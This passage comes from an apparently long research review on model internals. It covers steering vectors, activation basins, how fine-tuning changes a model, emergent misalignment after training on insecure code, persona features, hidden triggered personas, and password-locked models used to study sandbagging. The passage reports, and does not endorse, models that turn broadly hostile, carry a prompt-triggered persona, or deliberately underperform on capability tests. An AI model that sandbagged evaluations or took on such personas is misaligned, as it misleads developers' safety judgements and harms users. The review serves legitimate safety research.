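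Success with a function vector therefore does not require recreating the natural activation where the vector is added. The model may still enter a natural state in later layers. Shih and colleagues intervened after layer 7 in Qwen, but built the vectors from attention heads in layers 16 to 18. In Llama, they intervened after layer 8 and used heads in layer 13. At the earlier layers, the last token's activation may not yet have contained much information about the task, so there may have been little to transplant. After the transplant, later layers could also still read the shuffled examples at earlier token positions. The vector might not match the natural activation at layer 7 but still produce an activation similar to the natural one at layer 18.

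To test whether the vector sets up a task state that can sustain itself, Shih and colleagues added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, across four language tasks, the task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This is evidence that the vector does not quickly set up such a state. It is not conclusive, because the layers in between may already have removed part of the vector, and subtracting all of it would then push the model in the opposite direction.

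In another test, the right answer was assigned to one of two arbitrary labels, and the labels were then swapped. Without steering, the models mostly followed the new assignment. The steering vector's effect did not reverse with the swap, so the vector was not acting as a general signal for "the correct answer".

The last four rows of the table show how much the direction mattered. Llama responded clearly only to the vector built for its task. In Qwen, three other directions derived from the model's activations, including one built for another task, did at least as well as the task's own vector. These figures are too uncertain to rank the four, but a different task's vector can also produce the effect, so a past-tense state is a poor explanation for it. The random direction had a weaker effect, so the vector's length alone does not explain the result either.

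All these results come from two combinations of model and task. Each used one layer and one token position, which were chosen because steering worked well there. The task, layer and steering strength differed along with the model, so the contrast does not establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, even though the right answers became readable only at about layers 28 to 32. Nadaf read the answers with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into token scores as if it came from the last layer. On tasks where the answer was not readable before steering, the vectors greatly changed the lens's output in Mistral but hardly changed it in Llama and Gemma, although steering worked there as well. Steering may therefore produce the same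 outward result in different ways in different models.

Steering also worked better on tasks that a model could already do to some extent without examples, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Nadaf takes this to confirm that function vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. The correlation fits that view, but it may also arise because some tasks are easier under any method.

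### How close must a natural state be?

Under the strictest standard, a steered activation is natural only if some prompt produces exactly the same activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost surely fail this standard. Prompts have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and the activations they produce are separate points in a continuous space. A steering vector has zero probability of moving one of these points exactly onto another. The proof assumes that the model was trained from random weights and uses smooth activation functions, and it covers steering vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another.

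Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This worked for unsteered activations but failed at the first token for all steered activations. The search considered only prompts of the same length as the original. When they instead picked the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour.

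Exactly reproducing a natural activation is too strict a test for a behavioural mode, because even adding a random vector far too small to affect any reply would fail it. A mode has to cover many inputs with different activations, so a more useful test is whether steering moves the model into the region those activations occupy.

Steering methods differ in how close they keep activations to those the model produces naturally. If natural activations lie along a curve, steering in a straight line tends to move them off it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared straight steering with steering along such a curve, in a task where the model's next-token predictions should follow a particular kind of probability distribution. Straight steering moved the predictions far from any distribution of that kind, while steering along the curve kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared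 Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) likewise found that steering along the curve gave outputs more like those the model produces without intervention.

### Basins in activation space

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions within which activations can vary with little effect on the output, as reported in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in", and gradually moved the last token's activation from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. The output barely changed at first, then changed sharply, then settled again. In networks with random weights, the output changed steadily. The boundaries between regions sharpened with training and were sharper in larger models.

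A model's resistance to a push also depends on the push's direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six models with directions for concepts such as gender, wealth and particular languages. A shorter push overcame the resistance along one such direction than along a mixture of two. The difference is small. For two equally sensitive directions, their fitted curve implies that a push along an even mixture must be about 5 per cent longer. Random directions showed no such difference.

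In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose that later layers draw activations into regions that lead to coherent text. They call these regions basins, like land where water drains to the lowest nearby point. To find the basins, they rotated an activation through a full circle without changing its length, ran each point on the circle through several layers, and measured how quickly the result changed from one point to the next. They identified basins by slow change and barriers by fast change.

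Pairs of natural activations usually had a barrier between them. Artificial activations with the same averages and correlations generally shared a basin, so those statistics alone do not explain the barriers.

Languages provide the clearest example. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles fell into three separate basins, with the English basin the largest. When Finlayson and colleagues moved an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one, the most probable next token changed from English to Chinese.

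They found a similar pair of basins for refusal and compliance in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Pushing only the first token of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and later tokens stayed in that basin without further steering. The model seems to have entered a mode, but this is one illustrative case, and a model that has started writing a refusal would probably continue it anyway.

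If basins matter for steering, a vector of fixed strength should sometimes undershoot or overshoot the target. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a separate strength for each token, so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. They compared this with fixed strengths on 10,000 English tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese and how often it was clearly not Chinese, as percentages. Most of the remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

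| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other pages: Chinese | Other pages: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average English–Chinese difference | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Lowest point of the basin | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best for each token, with hindsight | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Aiming for the basin beat the best fixed strength by 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and 3 on the other pages. The researchers had tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia, so the larger gain on other text suggests that the basins capture something more general. The improvement is modest, though, and the last row shows that the lowest point was often not the best point to steer to. Finlayson and colleagues describe the work as largely exploratory.

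Steering that lands in a basin is a better candidate for a mode switch than steering that only produces the right output. Natural activations occupy basins, later layers tend to keep activations there, and the language basins appeared across different texts. But a basin is not necessarily a mode. Janiak and colleagues found a boundary between prompts ending in "very" and "in", a difference that may matter only for the next few words. Artificial activations in a basin can also shrink at layers where natural ones grow, although this difference fades over subsequent layers.

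The language experiment also counted any Chinese character as a success, whether or not the output made sense. A stricter version would follow the state-tracking test by steering the model into the Chinese basin and then varying the question. A model that had switched language should answer each question differently and appropriately in Chinese, while one that had only become more likely to produce Chinese characters might repeat the same few whatever the question.

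## What does fine-tuning change when it changes a model's character?

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks and concluded that fine-tuning rarely destroys an ability, even though it overwrites the network's weights. In their account, fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of an existing ability. The ability then seems to have changed or gone, although the network still computes it.

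### The wrapper account

Jain and colleagues used small transformers whose abilities they had chosen, because a large language model's abilities are hard to determine. They built some with Tracr, a tool that converts a program into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a network trained on the grammar learned several tasks, including counting the letters a, b and c in a string. They then fine-tuned it only to count b.

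In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so a network that could already count a could get the count of b by adding one. If the first round of training had included very little counting of b, the network relied on this shortcut and failed on new strings without the pattern. It also stopped counting a correctly.

To find out whether the fine-tuned network had lost the ability to count a's, Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons (single units in the network) whose removal most helped it count them. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate (small weight changes at each step), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. Removing so few neurons could hardly have created a counting procedure, so the old one must have survived.

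In most cases, probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activations, could also predict the number of a's about as well after fine-tuning as before. This is weaker evidence, because the network may not use that information.

Finally, they retrained the networks to count a. Networks that had not needed the shortcut recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that relied on it took about 3,000, only about a third fewer than a comparison network that had learned to count b but never a. That network needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

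Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist for the most effective of three suppression methods. The other two methods left twists in 31 to 69 per cent of stories, so retraining had less to restore.

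| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

All three models end up with similar results, so the evidence that an ability survived is how quickly it recovers. A claim that an ability "came back quickly" means little without a comparison like the one in the last row.

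The wrapper account also has exceptions, because heavier fine-tuning can damage abilities that gentle fine-tuning tends to leave in place. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth of the original learning rate instead of a hundredth, and the old ability was useful only through the shortcut, probes recovered the count of "a" less accurately.

Later work has mostly supported the account. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, identifies who receives something in a sentence. Fine-tuning on this task strengthened the mechanism the model already used, and training on corrupted examples changed it only locally. The model recovered when retrained on the original data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, concludes that current fine-tuning methods mainly make shallow edits, and that training a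 model to refuse harmful requests may therefore be easy to undo. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dominant view is that fine-tuning on example responses mostly elicits existing abilities, partly because about a thousand examples can be enough to make a model a good assistant. The same summary warns that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes it hallucinate more.

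### Emergent misalignment

A wrapper around counting affects one task, but in February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow task had changed its conduct in many unrelated situations. They call this emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several extensions.

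Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each response consisted only of code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the response mentioned the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks. But it also praised Nazi ideology, gave harmful advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of open questions such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?", 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent. The researchers used GPT-4o to grade the answers for harm and coherence, and discarded the incoherent ones.

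Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three controls: one trained on secure code, one trained on the same insecure code but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and one trained to comply with harmful requests. None became misaligned in the same broad way. The teaching control is the most informative because its training responses were identical to those in the main experiment. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. The control trained to comply helps distinguish emergent misalignment from a loss of refusal, since the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit requests for harm.

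A later test of the teaching control showed that, in GPT-4.1 at least, stating a legitimate purpose had limited where the misalignment appeared without fully preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues put the test questions in a teaching context similar to the training data. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version then gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

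Betley and colleagues also produced this misalignment without code, by fine-tuning on lists of numbers. They had a model write the lists after telling it to be evil, then removed that instruction from the training data. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training examples.

The effect also appeared in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B with no assistant training, so assistant training is not its only source. The exact rate in that model is hard to interpret because, after fine-tuning, it answered every question with code, which made it difficult to tell a hostile answer from another insecure program.

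### OpenAI's search for persona features

If fine-tuning on one narrow task changes so many behaviours, it may have strengthened something they share. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini. Because a reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues take this result as a hint that training draws on a representation the model already has.

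Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most. The team built its dictionary of 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on text from its original training data, before any of the harmful fine-tuning.

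Their search had four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and added each one to the original model's activations, to see which caused misaligned answers.
3. They adjusted the steering strength for the best candidates, allowing at most 10 per cent of answers to be incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.
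4. They read the texts that activated these ten.

The strongest feature responded mainly to speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

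The original o3-mini, a reasoning model, often referred to its role as ChatGPT while working out a reply. After training that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

The features are better described as a set of related characters than as a single switch for evil, and different training data bring out these characters in different proportions. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Models fine-tuned on different data also misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the effect of any one feature.

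### How easily does the old character return?

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it briefly on secure ones. After 35 steps, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous reply. The paper gives the number of secure examples as 120 in one place, but a summary table lists 200 for full suppression of the misalignment. Either way, the retraining used at most about 3 per cent as many examples as the training on insecure programs.

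Good health advice had nothing to do with code but worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned after 35 steps. After re-alignment, though, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Its general character had largely recovered while some of its habit of writing insecure code remained, so the two are at least partly separable. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

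Dubiński and colleagues tested re-alignment more severely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After all 10,000 examples, the model looked aligned on the usual questions. When they told it to write its answers inside a Python string, as in its earlier training, 0.41 per cent of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The remaining effect is small, but most of it would not have shown up on ordinary test questions.

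The remaining effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmless conversation with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time with the Python instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 per cent of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even at 90 per cent insecure code. The harmless data had mostly confined the misaligned answers to prompts with that instruction.

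Fine-tuning can even give a model an entire character that rarely appears until a prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. They put the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" before every example to try to stop the persona from spreading to other contexts. Without any instruction, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. With the training instruction restored, the models did so nearly every time (the analysis excluded one model on which the method had failed). Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

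These results are consistent with the idea of a mode, since a network can enter a mode in response to a cue. But they limit what re-alignment can show. When unwanted behaviour disappears from a test, the network may have lost the disposition, or it may now need a more specific prompt to show it.

### The same features in open models

Few outsiders can inspect GPT-4o's activations, so it mattered whether the OpenAI result would hold in models that anyone can download. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four such models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a second copy on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes caused by the subject alone.

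Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules). It weakened features for refusal, safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 promising features per model and steered with each, again allowing at most 10 per cent incoherent answers. About a fifth of the features caused misalignment. The table compares steering with the strongest feature in each model to harmful fine-tuning on the three subjects.

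| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 25.4–35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 16.7–27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9–27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7–26.7% |

The 62 per cent figure comes from one feature in one model, and the other three results are much closer to those of fine-tuning. That feature also turned Gemma 3 into something of a caricature, which called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that the plans were hypothetical.

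As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 features picked at random from the 200 that harmful training had strengthened most. The highest rate of coherent misalignment for each random feature averaged 0.2 per cent or less, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for the features chosen by meaning. A feature that harmful training strengthens therefore does not necessarily cause the misalignment.

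Steering also reduced misalignment. Subtracting one feature from the misaligned Gemma 2 models cut misaligned answers to about 1 per cent. In the models trained on medical advice, adding back features that harmful training had weakened reduced misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent in Llama, from 20.7 to 2.5 in Qwen and from 27.5 to 1.3 in Gemma 2. The feature added back in Llama represented claims to be an assistant. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct, and the features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at removing it.

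### Where the features might come from

Vetter and colleagues also asked what kind of text could have given the models these features. The companies have not published their training data, so the researchers substituted a million web pages from an open collection. They ranked the pages by how strongly each activated the 23 features they analysed. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking or cynical opinion pieces. Such pages are plausible sources, but strong activation does not prove that a feature came from similar text.

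The researchers also fine-tuned models on the pages that had ranked highest. For 21 of the 23 features, training on the top 1,000 raw pages strengthened the feature as expected. But this training did not make the models reliably misaligned. Even after another model had tidied selected pages into questions and answers, the most misaligned fine-tuned model had a misalignment rate of 4.6 per cent, and nearly a third of its answers were incoherent.

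The result changed when a model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on 1,000 of these pairs made 10.4 per cent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with less than 10 per cent incoherent. At the same learning rate, training on pairs inspired by random pages made 4.0 per cent misaligned. So the subject matter contributed to the effect, but the training data also had to be in a suitable form.

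Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that the character already exists after the original training and fine-tuning attaches it to the role of assistant. On this view, training on an assistant's replies in a villain's voice makes that link, but training on web pages about a villain does not. The experiment cannot rule out that some other property of model-written text made the difference.

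### The case for a mode switch

The argument that emergent misalignment is a change of mode starts from the claim that the features involved existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Part of the evidence for this claim is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues built their dictionary of features before the harmful fine-tuning, and Vetter and colleagues used published dictionaries. As Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, this method can show which existing features became stronger or weaker, but it can't detect a feature that fine-tuning created. Steering provides better evidence, because adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave across many subjects without any harmful training. The network could therefore already produce that behaviour.

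The breadth of the change also suggests that the network already associates insecure code, bad financial advice, cruelty and deception with certain kinds of character, and that training on one of these behaviours makes the whole character more likely. The 6,000 insecure programs are unlikely to have taught each behaviour separately. Training on about a hundred secure programs reversed the change, which supports the same explanation, because so few examples could hardly have retaught good conduct on every subject.

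Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from real users. For each prompt, they measured how far its activation in the original model was from the average activation of the fine-tuning data. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. This makes the spread of misalignment partly predictable before training. They report no such trend when they instruct a model to play an evil persona, and conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the whole model to an evil character.

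Results from Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, also challenge the idea that all misaligned models share one misalignment direction. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

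This is a good argument against a universal evil switch. It is a weaker argument against the claim that fine-tuning selects among existing characters, because different datasets could select different characters, and the choice could depend on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of dependence on context. But a mode has to be consistent across many inputs, and the correlation with distance shows that this consistency has limits.

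### Does the model also lose the ability to play characters?

Costa and Vicente (2026) raise a different objection in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. A model that switches to a darker character should still be able to play all the others. They argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters and keep them distinct, which they call the persona model. In this report's terms, part of the change would then be a loss of capability.

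Costa and Vicente compared the original versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models with versions fine-tuned on secure code and versions fine-tuned on insecure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora. In each role, it rated 30 statements from a moral values questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. It rated each statement ten times, with token sampling set to be only slightly random.

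They calculated two main quantities from the answers. Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average of character $p$'s ten ratings on question $q$, and $\sigma_{pq}$ their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q} \operatorname{sd}_p(\mu_{pq}), \qquad R = \left(\frac{1}{3000}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}\right)^{-1}$$

Susceptibility, $S$, is higher when answers differ more between characters. Robustness, $R$, measures how consistently the same character repeats its answers. Costa and Vicente also compared the overall distribution of ratings before and after fine-tuning using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

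Their last measure looks at activations. They gave the three versions of one model, Qwen3 235B, 1,000 character descriptions and recorded an activation for each. The participation ratio estimates how many directions these activations effectively vary along:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. If four directions have equal variation, the ratio is 4. If one has 7 units of variation and the other three have 1 each, it is about 1.9. Moving every activation by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift towards a dark character could not reduce it.

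| Measure | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from the original ratings | 0.57 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Average change in robustness | −60% | −75% |
| GPT-4o ratings of 0 or 5 (originally 19%) | 48% | 73% |
| Participation ratio at Qwen3's last layer | about −3.5% | −10.5% |

After insecure-code training, the characters gave more extreme answers and were less consistent when asked the same question again, sometimes changing their answers completely. GPT-4o's ten ratings differed by at least four points in 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after secure-code training and none in the original model.

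General damage does not easily explain this, because none of the four models showed a clear loss on a sample of MMLU exam questions. GPT-4o also performed perfectly when it had to look up a number in a table and reply in the same format as the questionnaire. A personality questionnaire gave similar results in GPT-4o. Training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice also reduced robustness, by 38 to 47 per cent in two Qwen models, compared with 26 per cent for good medical advice.

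Even so, much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself. Robustness is the inverse of the average variation, so the 60 per cent fall after fine-tuning on secure code means that answers varied about 2.5 times as much as before. The 75 per cent fall after fine-tuning on harmful data means that they varied about 4 times as much. The difference between these two increases is the evidence for a specific effect of harmful data.

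The rise in susceptibility also counts against the claim that characters become less distinct. It averaged 70 per cent, so the characters' average answers moved further apart. Costa and Vicente attribute this to cruder portrayals, in which mild agreement or disagreement becomes total. That is plausible, but a blunt or sarcastic character who exaggerates every role would also raise susceptibility.

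The participation ratio avoids this ambiguity, but the difference between the insecure and secure versions was small, averaging about half a percentage point over all 94 layers. It became substantial only near the end of the network. The comparison also uses only one training run of each kind in one model.

Costa and Vicente also asked three of the original models to play eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. In these roles, the models gave care and fairness low ratings. The insecure-code models, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness highly and usually raised their ratings of other values. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switched the models to one of those eight characters. It is weaker evidence against a switch to the sarcastic characters prominent in OpenAI's results, because none of the eight was mainly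 sarcastic.

### What would decide between the two readings?

Costa and Vicente point out that the two readings are compatible, since a model could adopt a darker character and also become worse at playing others. They propose repeating the harmful fine-tuning while also training the model to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character, then testing it on new characters and questions. If the model still became misaligned but played the characters as well as before, a change of character would be possible without collapse. If every attempt to preserve the characters also prevented misalignment, the two would be harder to separate.

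As a second test, researchers could re-align a misaligned model by training it on the 120 to 200 secure programs that restored GPT-4o's good behaviour, then repeat the questionnaire. If the extra instability disappeared along with the misalignment, it was probably part of the dark character's way of answering. If the model behaved well but still played characters less reliably than one trained only on secure code, the harmful training had probably caused damage separate from the misalignment.

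Steering could test the same point without changing any weights, by adding the toxic persona feature to the original model at a strength low enough to keep its answers coherent. If the model then gave the same extreme and inconsistent ratings, those ratings would not show that fine-tuning had broken the mechanism for playing characters.

Showing that a model has lost an ability also requires a serious attempt to elicit it. The questionnaire described each character briefly and scored a single number. With fuller descriptions and examples of each character's earlier answers, the misaligned model might match the secure-code version. If the gap persisted under the best prompts and a stated amount of retraining, that would be much stronger evidence of collapse.

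## Can an ability that was deliberately locked be brought back?

It is hard to prove that a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o has kept or lost a particular ability, because nobody has a complete record of what the model could do before fine-tuning. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability themselves. A password-locked model does a task well when the prompt contains a certain string and badly otherwise. Its makers can confirm that the ability is there by entering the password and measuring it, then test whether fine-tuning or steering brings it back without the password.

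The practical reason for this work is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide whether and how to release a model, so a model that sandbagged would look safer than it was.

### How a password lock works

To make a lock, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate a strong model's answers when a problem had the password around it, and a much weaker model's answers when the password was missing. In the coding task, for instance, a version of Deepseek with 7 billion weights learned to program like Pythia 1B, a far smaller model, unless it saw the password.

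The password must not help to solve the problem, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test. An arbitrary string contains no information about the problem, so the locked network is capable of at least the score it gets with the password.

That score also gives a scale for judging other methods. The gap recovered is

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

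where the three values of $A$ are the accuracy after the intervention, without the password and with it. A model that scores 10 per cent when locked, 60 with the password and 50 after an intervention has recovered 80 per cent of the gap. If it scored 70 after the intervention, $R$ would be 120 per cent, and the extra 10 points would need some explanation other than the removal of the lock.

### A few demonstrations are often enough

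Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and MMLU. They used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing. To unlock a model, they fine-tuned it on correct answers to prompts without the password.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because an MMLU answer is a single letter, which contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

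The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B itself. But they often stayed far below the level they reached with the password, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for anyone testing a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people or models available to demonstrate the task.

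The recovery also spread beyond the subject of the demonstrations. Training on 512 examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in all areas as effectively as training on examples from the whole range. In a model locked on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one task unlocked the other. Some transfer persisted when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with, and the transfer on MMLU varied by subject. Demonstrations were less effective when they came from a subject left out of the lock's training data.

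Training on rewards is an alternative when nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise a correct answer. In one method, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers in each round and fine-tuned it on the best 64. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and code critiques. It did much worse in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia 1B hardly ever solves a problem. If one answer in a thousand is right, a round of 640 contains fewer than one correct answer on average, so nearly all of the 64 used for training are wrong. Rewards failed altogether when the lock made the model produce random tokens, because the model still had the ability but never showed it, which left nothing to reward.

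### Why a score of 4 per cent is suspicious

Some locks teach a model to give wrong answers rather than to imitate a weaker model. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), Tan, Le and Williams-King trained locks on 240 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared once with the password, labelled with the correct letter, and once without it, labelled with a wrong letter.

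Locked models can score well below chance, which ignorance can't explain. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) tested six locked models on 100 easy science questions with four options each. Guessing would get about 25 right, but the locked models got between 0 and 14. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B instructed to answer incorrectly, got 4. The chance of guessing 4 or fewer correctly is about one in 57 million. A network that misses the right answer this reliably must have information about which answer is right.

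The score does not show how many questions the network can answer correctly, though, because a wrong answer is easier to find than a right one. A network that could always identify one wrong option, but could not choose between the other three, would score 0 when selecting wrong answers and only 33 per cent when selecting right ones. Qwen scored 96 per cent under an honest prompt, which shows far more ability than could be inferred from its 4 per cent score.

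A score near zero can also have other causes, for example replies in a format that the test doesn't accept, but format was not a problem here because the test compared only the model's scores for the four answer letters. A model that sandbags well would avoid such a revealing result. Models locked to imitate a weaker model make the weaker model's mistakes, so their scores look like those of an unlocked network with less ability.

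### Setting the coordinate to its honest value

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities. Fine-tuning worked and adding steering vectors did not, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). On code generation, only fine-tuning succeeded. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

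Le and colleagues replied in August 2026 with a different steering operation, which they call reference-grafting. They recorded a locked model's activations on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then ran the model without the password and set the activations' coordinate along this direction to its average value with the password. They used a search to choose up to five layers to edit, selecting those that brought the locked model's predictions closest to its honest ones.

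In each of eleven models with trained locks, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, grafting recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap on new science questions, about as much as fine-tuning. The table shows five of these models and, for comparison, the result of setting the coordinate to zero.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% |
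| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 101% | 101% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 92% | 68% |
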